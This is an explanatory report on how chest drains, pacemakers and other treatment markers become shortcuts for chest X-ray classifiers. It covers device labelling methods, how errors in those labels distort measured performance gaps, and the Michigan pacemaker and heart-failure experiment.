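# Support devices and treatment markers as shortcuts in chest radiograph classifiers

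## Devices on chest radiographs and how a classifier comes to depend on them

A chest radiograph classifier is a program that scores a chest X-ray for several findings, such as fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart. Developers train these programs on large archives of hospital images, many of which show medical equipment such as breathing tubes, catheters, pacemakers and monitoring wires. Patients who are seriously ill or already under treatment have more of this equipment, so its presence predicts many findings, and a classifier can learn to give a higher score because the image contains a tube. The tube is then a shortcut, an image feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease and may not predict the label elsewhere.

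In this report, a support device is any visible tube, line, lead or implant. A treatment marker is anything in the image, including support devices and surgical wires, that shows the patient has been treated or monitored.

### What the image shows

X-rays pass through the chest to a detector. Air absorbs little and appears dark. Fluid and soft tissue appear grey to white, and bone and metal appear white. A patient who can stand does so facing the detector, with the beam entering from behind. For a bedridden patient, staff bring a mobile machine and take the image from the front, which usually makes it harder to read.

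Five findings recur in the experiments on devices. The definitions of effusion, atelectasis and pneumothorax follow the *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (Bankier, MacMahon and colleagues, 2024).

- Pleural effusion is excess fluid in the pleural space, the thin gap between the two layers of membrane around the lung. A small effusion blunts the sharp angle where the diaphragm meets the ribs.
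- Pulmonary edema is fluid in the lung tissue itself, often a result of heart failure.
- Atelectasis is the partial or complete collapse of a lung or a part of one, which then looks smaller and whiter than normal.
- Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, visible as a widened heart shadow.
- Pneumothorax is air in the pleural space, which can let the lung collapse. On an upright image a thin curved line marks the edge of the lung; in a patient lying flat the air may be difficult to detect.

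Radiologists also use the image to check the equipment. *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)*, a guide for radiologists, recommends identifying every device before looking for any disorder of the heart or lungs. The table lists the common devices. Most of the descriptions come from *Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Gambato, Scotti and colleagues, 2023), a review of devices and their complications.

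| Device or marker | Purpose | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Endotracheal tube | Connects the windpipe to a ventilator | A tube with a dense strip, ending about 5 cm above the point where the windpipe divides |
| Central line | Delivers drugs and fluids into a large vein near the heart | A thin white line from the neck or collarbone towards the heart |
| Nasogastric tube | Feeds the patient or empties the stomach | A line down the middle of the chest that crosses the diaphragm |
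| Chest drain | Removes air or fluid from the pleural space | A tube through the chest wall, with its tip high for air and low for fluid |
| Pacemaker | Monitors and corrects the heart rhythm | A metal case below the collarbone with leads running to the heart |
| ECG leads | Record the electrical activity of the heart | Wires and electrodes on the skin, lying across the image |
| Sternal wires | Hold the breastbone together after open-heart surgery | A column of small metal loops in the midline |

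Chest radiographs without devices are rare in intensive care. Moreira, Afonso and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of medical devices in thoracic radiograms in intensive care unit*, reviewed 2,312 radiographs from one Portuguese hospital and selected one for each of 572 admissions, taking the first image with the largest number of devices. Only three showed no device. Central lines appeared on 84.5% of the images analyzed, monitoring leads on 83.3%, endotracheal tubes on 73.6%, drains on 14.3% and pacemakers on 1.9%. These percentages run high because of how the images were selected. *Deep learning for tubes and lines detection in critical illness* reports lower frequencies, with 178 endotracheal tubes, 151 sets of ECG leads, 148 central lines and 39 nasogastric tubes among 303 intensive care patients.

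### How a device comes to predict a finding

One reason a classifier comes to depend on devices is that sicker patients tend to have more of them. A patient whose lungs are failing needs a ventilator, and therefore an endotracheal tube, and will usually have a central line and ECG leads as well. The same patient is likely to have edema, an effusion or areas of collapse. Across a hospital's archive, ECG leads therefore appear more often on images that show these findings, even though the leads don't treat them.

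Devices also become linked to the findings they are used to treat. A doctor who sees a large pneumothorax inserts a chest drain, so the drain on the next image results from the diagnosis. This link is much more specific than the link through severity. A drain indicates air or fluid in the pleural space, whereas an ECG lead indicates only that someone thought the patient was worth monitoring. Pacemakers can become linked to heart disease in a similar way. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) gives the example of a hospital whose clinical protocols leave heart failure over-represented among the pacemaker patients in its data.

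The association between devices and disease through severity weakens on a ward where every patient wears ECG leads, because the leads no longer distinguish sicker patients from the rest. The association through treatment fails at particular stages of an illness. A patient with a pneumothorax has no drain before treatment, and the drain may stay in for a while after the lung has re-expanded and the pneumothorax is gone.

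Sometimes the device causes the finding. Gambato and colleagues describe how inserting a central line can puncture the pleura and cause a pneumothorax, and how an endotracheal tube pushed in too far can enter one main airway and leave the opposite lung to collapse. Hospitals also take radiographs because they have just inserted a device. *Chest radiography practice in critically ill patients*, a postal survey of Dutch intensive care units, found that 98% of responding units obtained a radiograph after inserting a chest tube, 84% after a central line and 75% after an endotracheal tube. An archive therefore contains more images with newly inserted devices than a random sample of patient-days would.

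### What training rewards

Most published work uses images from a few public collections. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) lists MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14, PadChest and CheXpert. Most of these images were labelled by a program that records which findings the radiologist's written report mentions, and nobody has outlined the disease on them.

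In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) used a common method to train a neural network on 167,291 images from MIMIC-CXR. They used report-derived labels for 13 categories and counted a finding as negative unless it was explicitly labeled positive, so uncertain and unlabeled findings were also counted as negative.

During training, the network converts the pixels of each image into a score between 0 and 1 for each finding. A loss function converts the mismatch between the score and the label, which is 0 or 1, into a penalty. The training program then adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this process over the whole collection many times. This standard method, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), aims for the lowest average penalty over all training images.

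The training process does not distinguish the device from the disease. An image with a pneumothorax and a drain is labelled 1, with no indication of where the pneumothorax is. The network can lower the penalty on that image by responding to either the drain or the edge of the collapsed lung. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) attribute the reliance on drains to a strong correlation between drain and pneumothorax combined with the absence of a separate label for the drain.

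Devices are also easy for a classifier to learn. Metal is dense and has sharp edges, and it stays visible when developers shrink the image before training. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues saw this in a network that classified bone and joint radiographs as normal or abnormal (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019). The network did better on abnormal images with metal hardware than on abnormal images overall, although few images contained hardware.

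An example shows how much a device can help the network predict disease. Suppose half of the training images show the disease, and 90% of the diseased patients and 10% of the healthy ones have a device. Then 90% of the patients with a device are diseased, compared with 10% of those without one. If the lungs in an image give no evidence either way, the score that minimizes the expected value of the usual logarithmic loss is 0.9 with a device and 0.1 without one. More generally, if the lung signs are otherwise alike in patients with and without devices, the presence of a device multiplies the odds of disease by 9 and its absence divides them by 9.

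*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes standard training as implicitly fitting each group of images to that group's proportion of disease in the training data. A network can therefore read the lungs correctly and still give a higher disease score because a device is present.

### Four groups and one threshold

To detect such a bonus, an evaluator has to sort the test images into four groups: diseased with a device, diseased without one, healthy with a device, and healthy without one. "Healthy" here means only that the patient lacks the finding in question. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) calls cases that match the training correlation "bias-aligned" and those that go against it "bias-contrasting". With devices, the bias-contrasting cases are diseased patients without a device and healthy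 patients with one.

Three measures matter for what follows.

- The threshold is the score above which the program reports the finding.
- Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whose scores exceed the threshold. The corresponding share of healthy patients is the false positive rate.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It involves no threshold.

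Consider an invented model that gives every patient in a group the same score.

| Group | Score | Result at a threshold of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased with device | 0.9 | Correct alarm |
| Healthy with device | 0.6 | False alarm |
| Diseased without device | 0.5 | Missed |
| Healthy without device | 0.2 | Correctly cleared |

Among patients with devices, the model scores every diseased patient 0.9 and every healthy patient 0.6, so the AUROC is 1. Among patients without devices, the scores are 0.5 for diseased patients and 0.2 for healthy ones, and the AUROC is again 1. But at a threshold of 0.55, the model misses every diseased patient without a device and flags every healthy patient with one.

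Pooling all the patients hides the problem almost completely. If 90% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy patients have devices, as in the training arithmetic above, the only pairs ranked in the wrong order are those with a diseased patient without a device and a healthy patient with one. These make up 10% × 10% = 1% of all pairs, so the pooled AUROC is 0.99. Pooled sensitivity is 90% and the pooled false positive rate is 10%, which would also look respectable.

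Changing the threshold helps only in part. At 0.4 the model detects every diseased patient but still flags every healthy patient with a device. At 0.7 it raises no false alarms but still misses every diseased patient without a device. Classifying every patient correctly would require two thresholds, such as 0.75 for patients with devices and 0.35 for the rest, and a program can apply both only if it has a record of which patients have devices. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) points out that ordinary use involves a single threshold, and one chosen on one population may not work as well for another.

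The pooled AUROC also depends on the mix of patients, even when the model stays the same. If a share *p* of the diseased and a share *q* of the healthy have devices, the invented model's AUROC is 1 − (1 − *p*)*q*. It is 0.75 when half of each group has devices, but 0.19, far worse than guessing, when 10% of the diseased and 90% of the healthy have them.

Real networks can behave similarly. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, a network with standard training on CheXpert had an AUROC of only 0.23 for pneumothorax on a test set that reversed the usual association with chest drains. Adjusting the trained network's scores so that they no longer reflected the different proportions of disease in the groups raised the AUROC to 0.73. The network had evidently extracted signs of pneumothorax from the images but given far more weight to the drain.

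### The choice of comparison group

In the invented example, the AUROC for diseased patients without devices is 1 when they are compared with healthy patients who also have no device, 0.9 when they are compared with all healthy patients, and 0 when they are compared with healthy patients who have a device. The AUROC for diseased patients with devices is 1 in all three comparisons. A study could therefore report a gap of 0, 0.1 or 1 between diseased patients with and without devices from the same scores, depending on the comparison group.

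Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, studied this problem in programs that score online comments for toxicity, where mentioning certain identities could raise the score. They used the same kind of four-way split and proposed reporting one AUROC within the subgroup and two that compare comments inside the subgroup with comments outside it. In their simulations, shifting all the scores in a subgroup did not change the AUROC within it, but one of the other two changed once the shift was large enough to put comments in the wrong order.

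Calculating AUROC separately for patients with and without a device exposes a classifier that recognizes the device instead of the disease. If a model responds only to the device, and devices are present in 90% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones, its pooled AUROC is 0.90, counting ties as half. Within each group, its AUROC is 0.5 because all the scores are equal. Within-group AUROC can still miss a classifier that recognizes the disease but adds a constant to the score when a device is present.

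The same pattern appears with groups unrelated to devices. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared patients within single hospitals and found that the AUROC of chest radiograph models did not differ significantly between race groups, but the false positive rate at the shared threshold did.

Seah and colleagues, most of them staff of the company that sells the classifier they tested, measured an AUROC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax over 2,557 studies and 0.986 among patients without a chest drain. The company had trained the classifier on 124 labeled findings, including drains, and the team took the result as evidence that such training protects against using drains as a shortcut. It may well do so, but a classifier that added a fixed amount to its pneumothorax score whenever a drain was present would get the same AUROC among patients without drains. The overall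 AUROC is not much more sensitive. It is based on comparing each study with pneumothorax to each study without, and the added amount could worsen the ranking only when the first has no drain and the second has one. By the team's counts, 65 of 166 pneumothoraces had no drain and 179 of the 2,391 other studies had one, so such pairs make up about 3% of the total. The result does rule out a classifier that fails to find pneumothorax when the image has no drain.

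An evaluator can also choose the comparison group by medical history. Wang and colleagues used discharge summaries from earlier admissions to estimate how likely each finding was before the image was taken. They then paired each positive image with a negative one of nearly equal likelihood, so that inferring the patient's history from the image would not help a classifier. AUROC fell substantially. They did not single out devices, and they acknowledge that the drop may instead have occurred because diseased and healthy patients with similar histories are harder to tell apart.

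The best-known precedent for the device experiments is a 2019 audit by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues of a classifier trained on ChestX-ray14, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) dataset of 112,120 frontal images from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the classifier's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain, and then labeled the pneumothorax cases in the test set for drains. The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without, and 80% of the positive test cases had drains. The paper does not state which healthy images each subgroup was compared with. If both had been compared with the same ones, the overall AUROC would be the weighted average of the two, about 0.91, so the comparison groups probably differed. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in the longer version published under the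 same title, added sensitivities of 0.99 with a drain and 0.85 without, at a threshold that correctly classifies half of the healthy images. They also noted that radiologists commonly miss small untreated pneumothoraces because they are subtle, so some of the gap may exist because the images without drains are harder, and that part would remain even if the classifier ignored drains.

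## How device labels were made for the large radiograph datasets

To sort radiographs into the four groups, an evaluator needs a device label for every image. Researchers have extracted these labels from radiologists' reports, had people label the images, or trained detectors to find tubes and lines. The labeling errors differ by method and affect how strongly a classifier appears to depend on devices.

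### Labels from reports

The most widely used device label is "Support Devices", which appears in CheXpert, with 224,316 images from Stanford Hospital, and MIMIC-CXR, with 377,110 images from a hospital in Boston. In both datasets, the label comes from the CheXpert labeler, a rule-based program that fills in 14 categories from the text of the radiology reports. The other 13 categories are "No Finding" and twelve abnormalities.

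According to *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020), the program searches the report, usually the radiologist's summary, for phrases from a long, hand-compiled list for each category. It then applies grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. If it finds no phrase from the list, it leaves the category blank. The table gives the results for 190,460 CheXpert reports.

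| Category | Positive | Negative | Uncertain | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 56.5% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 40.2% |
| Pleural effusion | 40.4% | 13.2% | 5.0% | 41.4% |
| Edema | 26.1% | 8.3% | 6.2% | 59.4% |
| Atelectasis | 15.7% | 0.5% | 15.7% | 68.2% |
| Cardiomegaly | 12.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 80.2% |
| Pneumothorax | 9.3% | 25.0% | 1.4% | 64.3% |

"Support Devices" is positive more often than any other category. It is rarely negative, because radiologists seldom write that there is no tube, the way they often do for pneumothorax. Anyone who uses the label to compare images with and without devices therefore has to count blank labels as "without". Some of those images will contain devices that the radiologist didn't mention, probably including ECG leads.

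These totals do not show how often a device and a given finding appear in the same report. The totals would be possible if every report of an effusion also had a device, or if none did. If devices and effusions were unrelated, about 43,500 of the 77,028 reports with an effusion (56.5%) would also have a positive device label. Any excess over that number would reflect an association. Researchers with access to the datasets can count the overlap directly, since each study has all 14 labels.

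Smit and colleagues documented two errors the labeler made with devices. One report noted the removal of PICC lines, long central lines that usually enter through a vein in the arm. The labeler matched the phrase "PICC lines" but had no rule for "removal", so it marked a device as present. Another report described a jugular introducer, a device in a neck vein. The phrase list did not include it, so the labeler left the category blank.

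The removal error is a particular problem in tests for shortcuts. Doctors often take out a chest drain because the lung has recovered, so the error puts images with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain into the "healthy with device" group. A classifier that relies on drains will give these images low scores, so its false positive rate in that group will look lower than it is.

Smit and colleagues built a replacement, CheXbert, which labeled both reports correctly. They trained a language model on the old labeler's output and then on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labeled by hand. They compared the two programs on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports using the F1 score, which combines the share of a program's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. A perfect program scores 1. CheXbert scored 0.888 for support devices, only 0.021 above the older labeler, compared with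 a gain of 0.151 for pneumonia.

The radiologists who supplied the correct answers for this comparison worked from the reports, so if a pacemaker was missing from a report, the correct answer was "blank". The F1 score therefore measures how well a program's labels match the report, and they may match the image less well. Rafferty and colleagues add that most labeling programs assign labels to a whole report, which may cover several images. If staff insert a tube between two images, both get the same device label.

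The "Support Devices" label does not identify the device. It covers chest drains, pacemakers and feeding tubes alike, although a drain is a strong clue to pneumothorax and a feeding tube is a weak one. The radiology reports do not always name the device either. One CheXpert report that Smit and colleagues reproduce says only that there is "no change in medical support devices".

Combining devices in this way can hide a shortcut. In the NIH audit, sensitivity was 0.99 with a drain and 0.85 without. Suppose an evaluator has only the general label, 40% of the pneumothorax patients with any device have a drain, and no other device affects the classifier. Sensitivity is then 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.906 in the group with devices and 0.85 in the group without. The gap shrinks from 14 percentage points to less than 6.

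### Labels from people

The 14 labels in ChestX-ray14 are all diseases, and Rafferty and colleagues note that its reports are not public, so someone has to look at the images to find out which ones show a drain.

A radiologist made the labels for the NIH audit, but Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, showed that two data science students with no experience of medical imaging could produce usable labels. The students learned from published guides what chest drains look like, then labeled frontal CheXpert images independently. They reviewed the images on which they disagreed and discarded those they could not settle, continuing until they had 300 images with both a pneumothorax and a drain.

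The team then trained a standard network on up to 24,000 CheXpert images, half of them with pneumothorax, and repeated the training on three different samples. They tested it on CheXpert, using the students' labels, and on ChestX-ray14, using the radiologist's. Each test set had 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 with neither pneumothorax nor a drain. Only the share of pneumothorax images with drains varied. The table gives the average AUROC after training on 24,000 images.

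| Pneumothorax images in the test set | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 with drains | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| 150 with drains, 150 without | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| 300 without drains | 0.767 | 0.655 |

Every row uses the same kind of healthy images, so the design avoids the uncertainty about comparison groups in the NIH audit. The mixed result on CheXpert falls almost exactly halfway between the other two, as expected. More training data raised the scores but left most of the gap. On CheXpert, the gap was 10.4 points with 4,000 training images and 8.0 points with 24,000.

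Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that the network used drains as a shortcut. But as in the NIH audit, some of the gap may exist only because the untreated cases were harder to see. The test sets contained no healthy patients with drains, who would have allowed a more direct test.

In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023), Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues extended the approach with a dataset called NEATX. Two of them, neither with a medical background, labeled 3,709 pneumothorax images from ChestX-ray14 for drains. They recorded how sure they were on a scale from 0 to 1 and kept the 3,543 images on which both were certain. They also labeled 1,011 images from PadChest, a Spanish dataset, for chest drains, endotracheal tubes, nasogastric tubes and tracheostomy tubes, which enter the windpipe through an opening in the neck.

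The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa against the labels that came with PadChest was 0.91 for tracheostomy tubes and 0.72 for chest drains, with moderate agreement for the other two. The PadChest labels came from written reports rather than a radiologist's reading of the images. A neural network extracted about 90% of them, and physicians assigned the rest. A disagreement could therefore mean that the annotators missed a tube or that the report did not mention a visible one.

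Cheplygina and colleagues could compare their labels with a radiologist's only indirectly. They had excluded every image that the radiologist labeled for the NIH audit from the set they annotated, so they had no shared images on which to calculate kappa. Instead, they trained a drain detector on their own non-expert labels and tested it on the radiologist's. Their best network had an AUROC of 0.92 on images with non-expert labels and 0.90 on a held-out set with the radiologist's labels. If the annotators had misunderstood what a drain looks like, the second figure should have been much lower. But the test would not reveal occasional mistakes, because a detector can learn the general appearance of a drain from imperfect labels.

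Drain labels may well be more reliable than the disease labels. When Cheplygina and colleagues compared the report-derived disease labels in ChestX-ray14 with experts' readings of the same images, agreement was moderate at best, and for edema it was slight or absent. Errors in the disease labels matter because an evaluator needs both labels to place an image in one of the four groups. The NEATX drain labels also cover only images with a pneumothorax label, so they can't be used to find patients without pneumothorax who have a drain.

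The team recommends non-expert labels for training but warns against using them to claim that one algorithm is better than another. It also cautions that its annotators spent considerable time studying the task, which paid crowdworkers might not do.

### Labels from detectors

A detector can label an entire archive in hours. *Review of Artificial Intelligence for Automated Assessment of Lines, Drains, and Airways* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) covers 41 studies from the preceding ten years. Some of the programs report only whether a device is present, which is enough for a basic device label. Others assess whether the device is in the right place, which is harder because the program must find both the tip and the surrounding anatomy.

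| Device | Presence | Correct or incorrect position |
|---|---|---|
| Endotracheal tube | AUROC 0.989 to 1.0 | AUROC 0.73 to 0.99 |
| Feeding and stomach tubes | AUROC 0.98 to 0.998 | AUROC 0.77 to 1.0 |
| Central lines | AUROC 0.90 to above 0.99 | AUROC 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Chest drains | AUROC 0.99 | Accuracy 0.88 |

The ranges cannot be used to rank the programs because they come from different patients and different definitions of a bad position. The review covers 16 devices but not pacemakers or ECG leads, which researchers often suspect of acting as shortcuts. These accuracy figures therefore do not measure how well a program would label either one.

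In *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (2023), Tang, Seah and colleagues looked for weaknesses that such averages might hide. They tested the commercial classifier that Seah and colleagues had examined for drains, and the lead author again worked for the vendor. A chest radiologist and an intensive care specialist agreed on the correct device labels for 2,557 studies. The classifier detected the presence of endotracheal tubes, central lines and nasogastric tubes with an AUROC above 0.998 for each.

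The classifier was less accurate at judging position, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.91 among patients who had the device. It did worst on PICC lines, with an AUROC of 0.79 for detecting an unsatisfactory position. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because PICC lines are thinner than other central lines and their tip positions vary more. The classifier also missed 10 of 45 badly placed endotracheal tubes, and all ten patients had a second device in the esophagus, usually a nasogastric tube. The second device may have caused these errors, although patients on a ventilator often have a nasogastric tube anyway.

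The near-perfect figures for presence come from images that were new to the classifier, but some came from the same sources as its training data. Performance can be much lower at a new hospital. *Deep learning for tubes and lines detection in critical illness* (2024) retrained the winning program from a 2021 competition, which classifies the position of tubes and lines as normal, borderline or abnormal. The average AUROC was 0.967 on held-out competition images but 0.70 on 303 images from the intensive care units of a Bangkok hospital. Nasogastric tubes were the hardest to classify, with an AUROC of 0.54. The hospital uses transparent ones, and two senior residents reading the same images without help scored only slightly higher, at 0.60 and 0.61.

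The same study compared images with and without ECG leads. For the position of endotracheal tubes, the AUROC was 0.90 without leads and 0.78 with them. The study did not test whether leads make a program miss the tube altogether. The authors think the metal in the leads obscures the tube and recommend removing them before imaging. Patients with leads may also have been sicker, with cloudier lungs. Only 38 of the 178 endotracheal tubes were in a borderline or abnormal position, so the comparison rests on few cases. For central lines, the leads made no significant difference.

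Even so, the study gives reason to expect that a detector's mistakes are not random. If one device makes another harder to assess, errors will be concentrated among patients with several devices, who are generally the sickest. The program also sometimes traced a pacemaker as if it were a central line, so anyone using its output to study central lines would partly be studying pacemakers. In a later experiment on chest drains, researchers who inspected a detector's labels also found errors.

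### Records of type, position and change

More recent systems record much more than whether a device is present. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) trained MAIRA-X, a model that drafts radiology reports, on 3.1 million studies from the Mayo Clinic, as described in *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*. They used a large language model to turn each existing report into a structured list of lines and tubes. Each entry gives the type of device, the side of the body, the tip location, whether the placement is correct, and what has changed since the previous image. If the radiologist left something out, the field is marked as not available.

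The result is a list of 1.47 million lines and tubes, covering 12 types and more than 50 tip locations. About 8.4% of the devices were misplaced. At least one device appears in 23% of the studies, compared with 56.5% of the CheXpert reports. The two hospitals treat different patients, and 42% of the Mayo studies were of outpatients. The definitions also differ, since the nine types that MAIRA-X was built to describe do not include pacemakers. The percentage of radiographs that "show a device" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which devices were counted.

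These extra fields would solve several of the problems with the CheXpert label for research on shortcuts. The device type separates drains from feeding tubes, and the tip location could help distinguish drains for air from drains for fluid. A record of change can show that a line has been removed, and it would let an evaluator compare images from just before and just after treatment.

The scheme still depends on what radiologists write. Nine radiologists reviewed the reports for 600 of the studies without knowing which ones MAIRA-X had written, and they flagged at least one error in about 15% of the original reports. Lines and tubes accounted for 38% of those errors. But the reviewers often disagreed. Three of them read each report, and more than 80% of the errors were flagged by only one of the three.

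In *CARE-X*, Ranjit, Porya and colleagues (2026) also treat naming the tubes and lines in an image and recognizing abnormal placement as separate tasks. For placement, their model also produces a probability, so a hospital can choose its own threshold. To test the model, radiologists labeled 1,047 images from an Indian hospital network for five conditions, including an abnormally placed tube or line. These placement labels are useful for patient safety but of little use for finding shortcuts, because patients with a correctly placed tube and patients with no tube both count as negative.

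The older public labels have similar gaps. Wang, He and colleagues point out that CLiP, a public dataset of catheter and line positions, uses the same device label for feeding tubes that end in the stomach and those that end in the small intestine.

### How labeling errors change a measured gap

Suppose 10,000 patients have a disease, and half of them also have a device. A classifier detects the disease in 95% of the patients with a device and 75% of those without one, a true gap of 20 percentage points. The labeling method misses 20% of the devices and wrongly reports a device in 10% of the patients without one. Its errors are unrelated to how easy the disease is to see.

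The group labeled "device" then contains 4,000 patients with a device and 500 without. The classifier detects the disease in 3,800 of those with a device and 375 of those without, a sensitivity of 92.8%. The group labeled "no device" contains 1,000 patients with a device and 4,500 without, and sensitivity there is 78.6%, so the measured gap is 14.1 points.

In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (*a* − *b*), where *a* is the share of the "device" group that really has a device and *b* is the share of the "no device" group that has one. For the same classifier, the result depends heavily on how common the device is, as the table shows.

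| Patients with a device | Devices missed | False device labels among patients without one | "Device" group that has one (*a*) | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 89% | 14.1 points |
| 10% | 20% | 10% | 47% | 8.9 points |
| 2% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 72% | 14.3 points |

The error rates in the last row come from one of the best endotracheal tube detectors in the 2026 review, which had a sensitivity of 99.4% and a specificity of 99.2%. If only 2% of 10,000 patients have a tube, this detector narrows the gap about as much as the crude method in the first row. It finds almost all of the 200 tubes, but it also reports tubes in 78 of the 9,800 patients without one. On an intensive care ward where three quarters of the patients have a tube, the same detector would leave the gap almost unchanged.

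The formula also applies to AUROC if both groups of diseased patients are compared with the same healthy ones. The 2022 CheXpert experiment measured a gap of 8.0 points between pneumothoraces with and without drains. If one image in twenty in each group had the wrong drain label, the true gap would be 8.0 ÷ 0.9, or about 8.9 points. Such random errors make a shortcut look weaker than it is, so they can't have caused a gap that a study has found.

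Label errors that are related to the disease can instead create a false gap in sensitivity. Suppose a classifier ignores devices and detects 80 of 100 diseased patients with a device and 80 of 100 without. The reports omit the device for 20 of the first 100, all with mild disease, and the classifier detects only 10 of these 20. Sensitivity is then 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, in the group labeled "device", and 90 out of 120, or 75%, in the group labeled "no device". The evaluator would measure a gap of 12.5 points even though the classifier does not use devices. A radiologist or a second annotator could check for this by examining a sample of the images labeled "no device", including both those the classifier got right and those it missed.

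## Pacemakers and heart failure: the Michigan experiment

The NIH audit and the CheXpert drain experiment compared images that may have differed in more than the drain. Experimenters have more control when they choose training patients so that a device and a disease always occur together, then test the network on patients in whom the two are unrelated. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Sarah Jabbour and four co-authors at the University of Michigan did this for pacemakers and for patients' age, sex, race and body mass index (BMI).

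### The patients and the labels

The team studied 1,296 patients admitted to one large hospital in 2017 and 2018 who developed acute hypoxemic respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply enough oxygen to the blood. They used the frontal radiographs taken closest to when the respiratory failure began. The network had to recognize heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly. Heart failure often shows on a radiograph as an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs.

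The labels were more careful than those in the public archives. At least two clinicians reviewed each patient's hospital chart and images and rated heart failure from 1 (very likely) to 4 (very unlikely), and the team split the average ratings at 2.5. The team also labeled pacemakers by looking at the images, so omissions in radiology reports did not affect those labels. About 9% of the patients had a pacemaker.

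The diagnoses still contain errors. *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2021) measured agreement among physicians who reviewed 1,618 patients from the same hospital and years. The reviewers agreed on heart failure 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.48. They could also see from the chart that a patient had a pacemaker, and some may have rated heart failure as more likely because of it. If so, part of the link between pacemaker and diagnosis would come from the labeling.

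### Tying the pacemaker to the diagnosis

The team first checked whether a network can recognize each attribute by training a separate network for each one and testing it on a fifth of the patients. For pacemakers, the AUROC was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.00), although a test set of that size would contain only about 23 pacemakers.

Next, the team built what the paper calls a "skewed" training set, in which pacemakers and heart failure were perfectly correlated. The team kept patients with heart failure only if they had a pacemaker, and patients without heart failure only if they had none. This left 757 patients, about 38 of them with heart failure. For comparison, the team trained another network on an "unskewed" set of 785 patients, about 47 with heart failure, in whom pacemakers and heart failure were unrelated.

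Finally, the team tested both networks on the same 111 patients, among whom heart failure was unrelated to any of the five attributes. A network that had learned only to detect pacemakers would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on these patients.

In this design, a drop in AUROC after skewed training indicates a shortcut, as happened with sex. The AUROC for heart failure was 0.81 after unskewed training and 0.66 after training on data in which sex predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The team repeated the test on the public archives, with pneumonia as the diagnosis and 1,000 test patients in each. Skewed training lowered the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.53 in MIMIC-CXR and from 0.82 to 0.63 in CheXpert.

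To judge whether a difference might be due to chance, the team redrew the test patients at random 1,000 times and counted how often the network with skewed training did better. A low percentage is evidence that the skew hurt performance. The table gives the results for the Michigan patients, with case counts calculated from the paper's rounded percentages.

| Attribute | Share of patients | AUROC for recognizing it | Heart failure cases in the skewed training set | Redraws in which skewed training did better |
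|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 63 or over | 55% | 0.72 | 137 | 20% |
| Female | 40% | 0.96 | 62 | 2% |
| BMI of 30 or more | 44% | 0.91 | 59 | 3% |
| Black | 9% | 0.66 | 7 | 0% |
| Pacemaker | 9% | 0.97 | 38 | 70% |

The pacemaker is the paper's opening example of a shortcut, but it was the only attribute whose skew did not lower performance. It was also the attribute that a network could recognize best.

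### What the pacemaker result can mean

The experiment gives little support for the simplest reading, that the network ignored the pacemaker and learned the signs of heart failure. The team notes the small number of positive cases and the wide error bars. But the appendix gives intervals of similar width for all five attributes, so wide error bars alone do not explain why the pacemaker differed.

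The rarity of pacemakers is a more specific problem, because it limits how far a shortcut can lower the AUROC. Suppose a network ranks 81% of pairs correctly when both patients have the same sex, but ranks every mixed pair by sex alone. If 40% of both the diseased and the healthy patients are women, 52% of pairs are of the same sex, and the network ranks half of the mixed pairs correctly by chance. The AUROC is then 0.52 × 0.81 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.66, which happens to match the team's result.

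If a network treats pacemakers the same way and 9% of each group has one, about 84% of pairs match, and the AUROC is 0.84 × 0.81 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.76. An equally strong shortcut would therefore lower the AUROC by 5 points instead of 15, and a test on 111 patients could easily miss it.

Black patients were equally rare in the cohort, yet the skew by race did lower performance, so rarity is not the whole explanation. But performance may instead have dropped because the network had fewer examples of heart failure to learn from. The training set skewed by race contained about 7 patients with the disease, compared with about 13 in the unskewed set.

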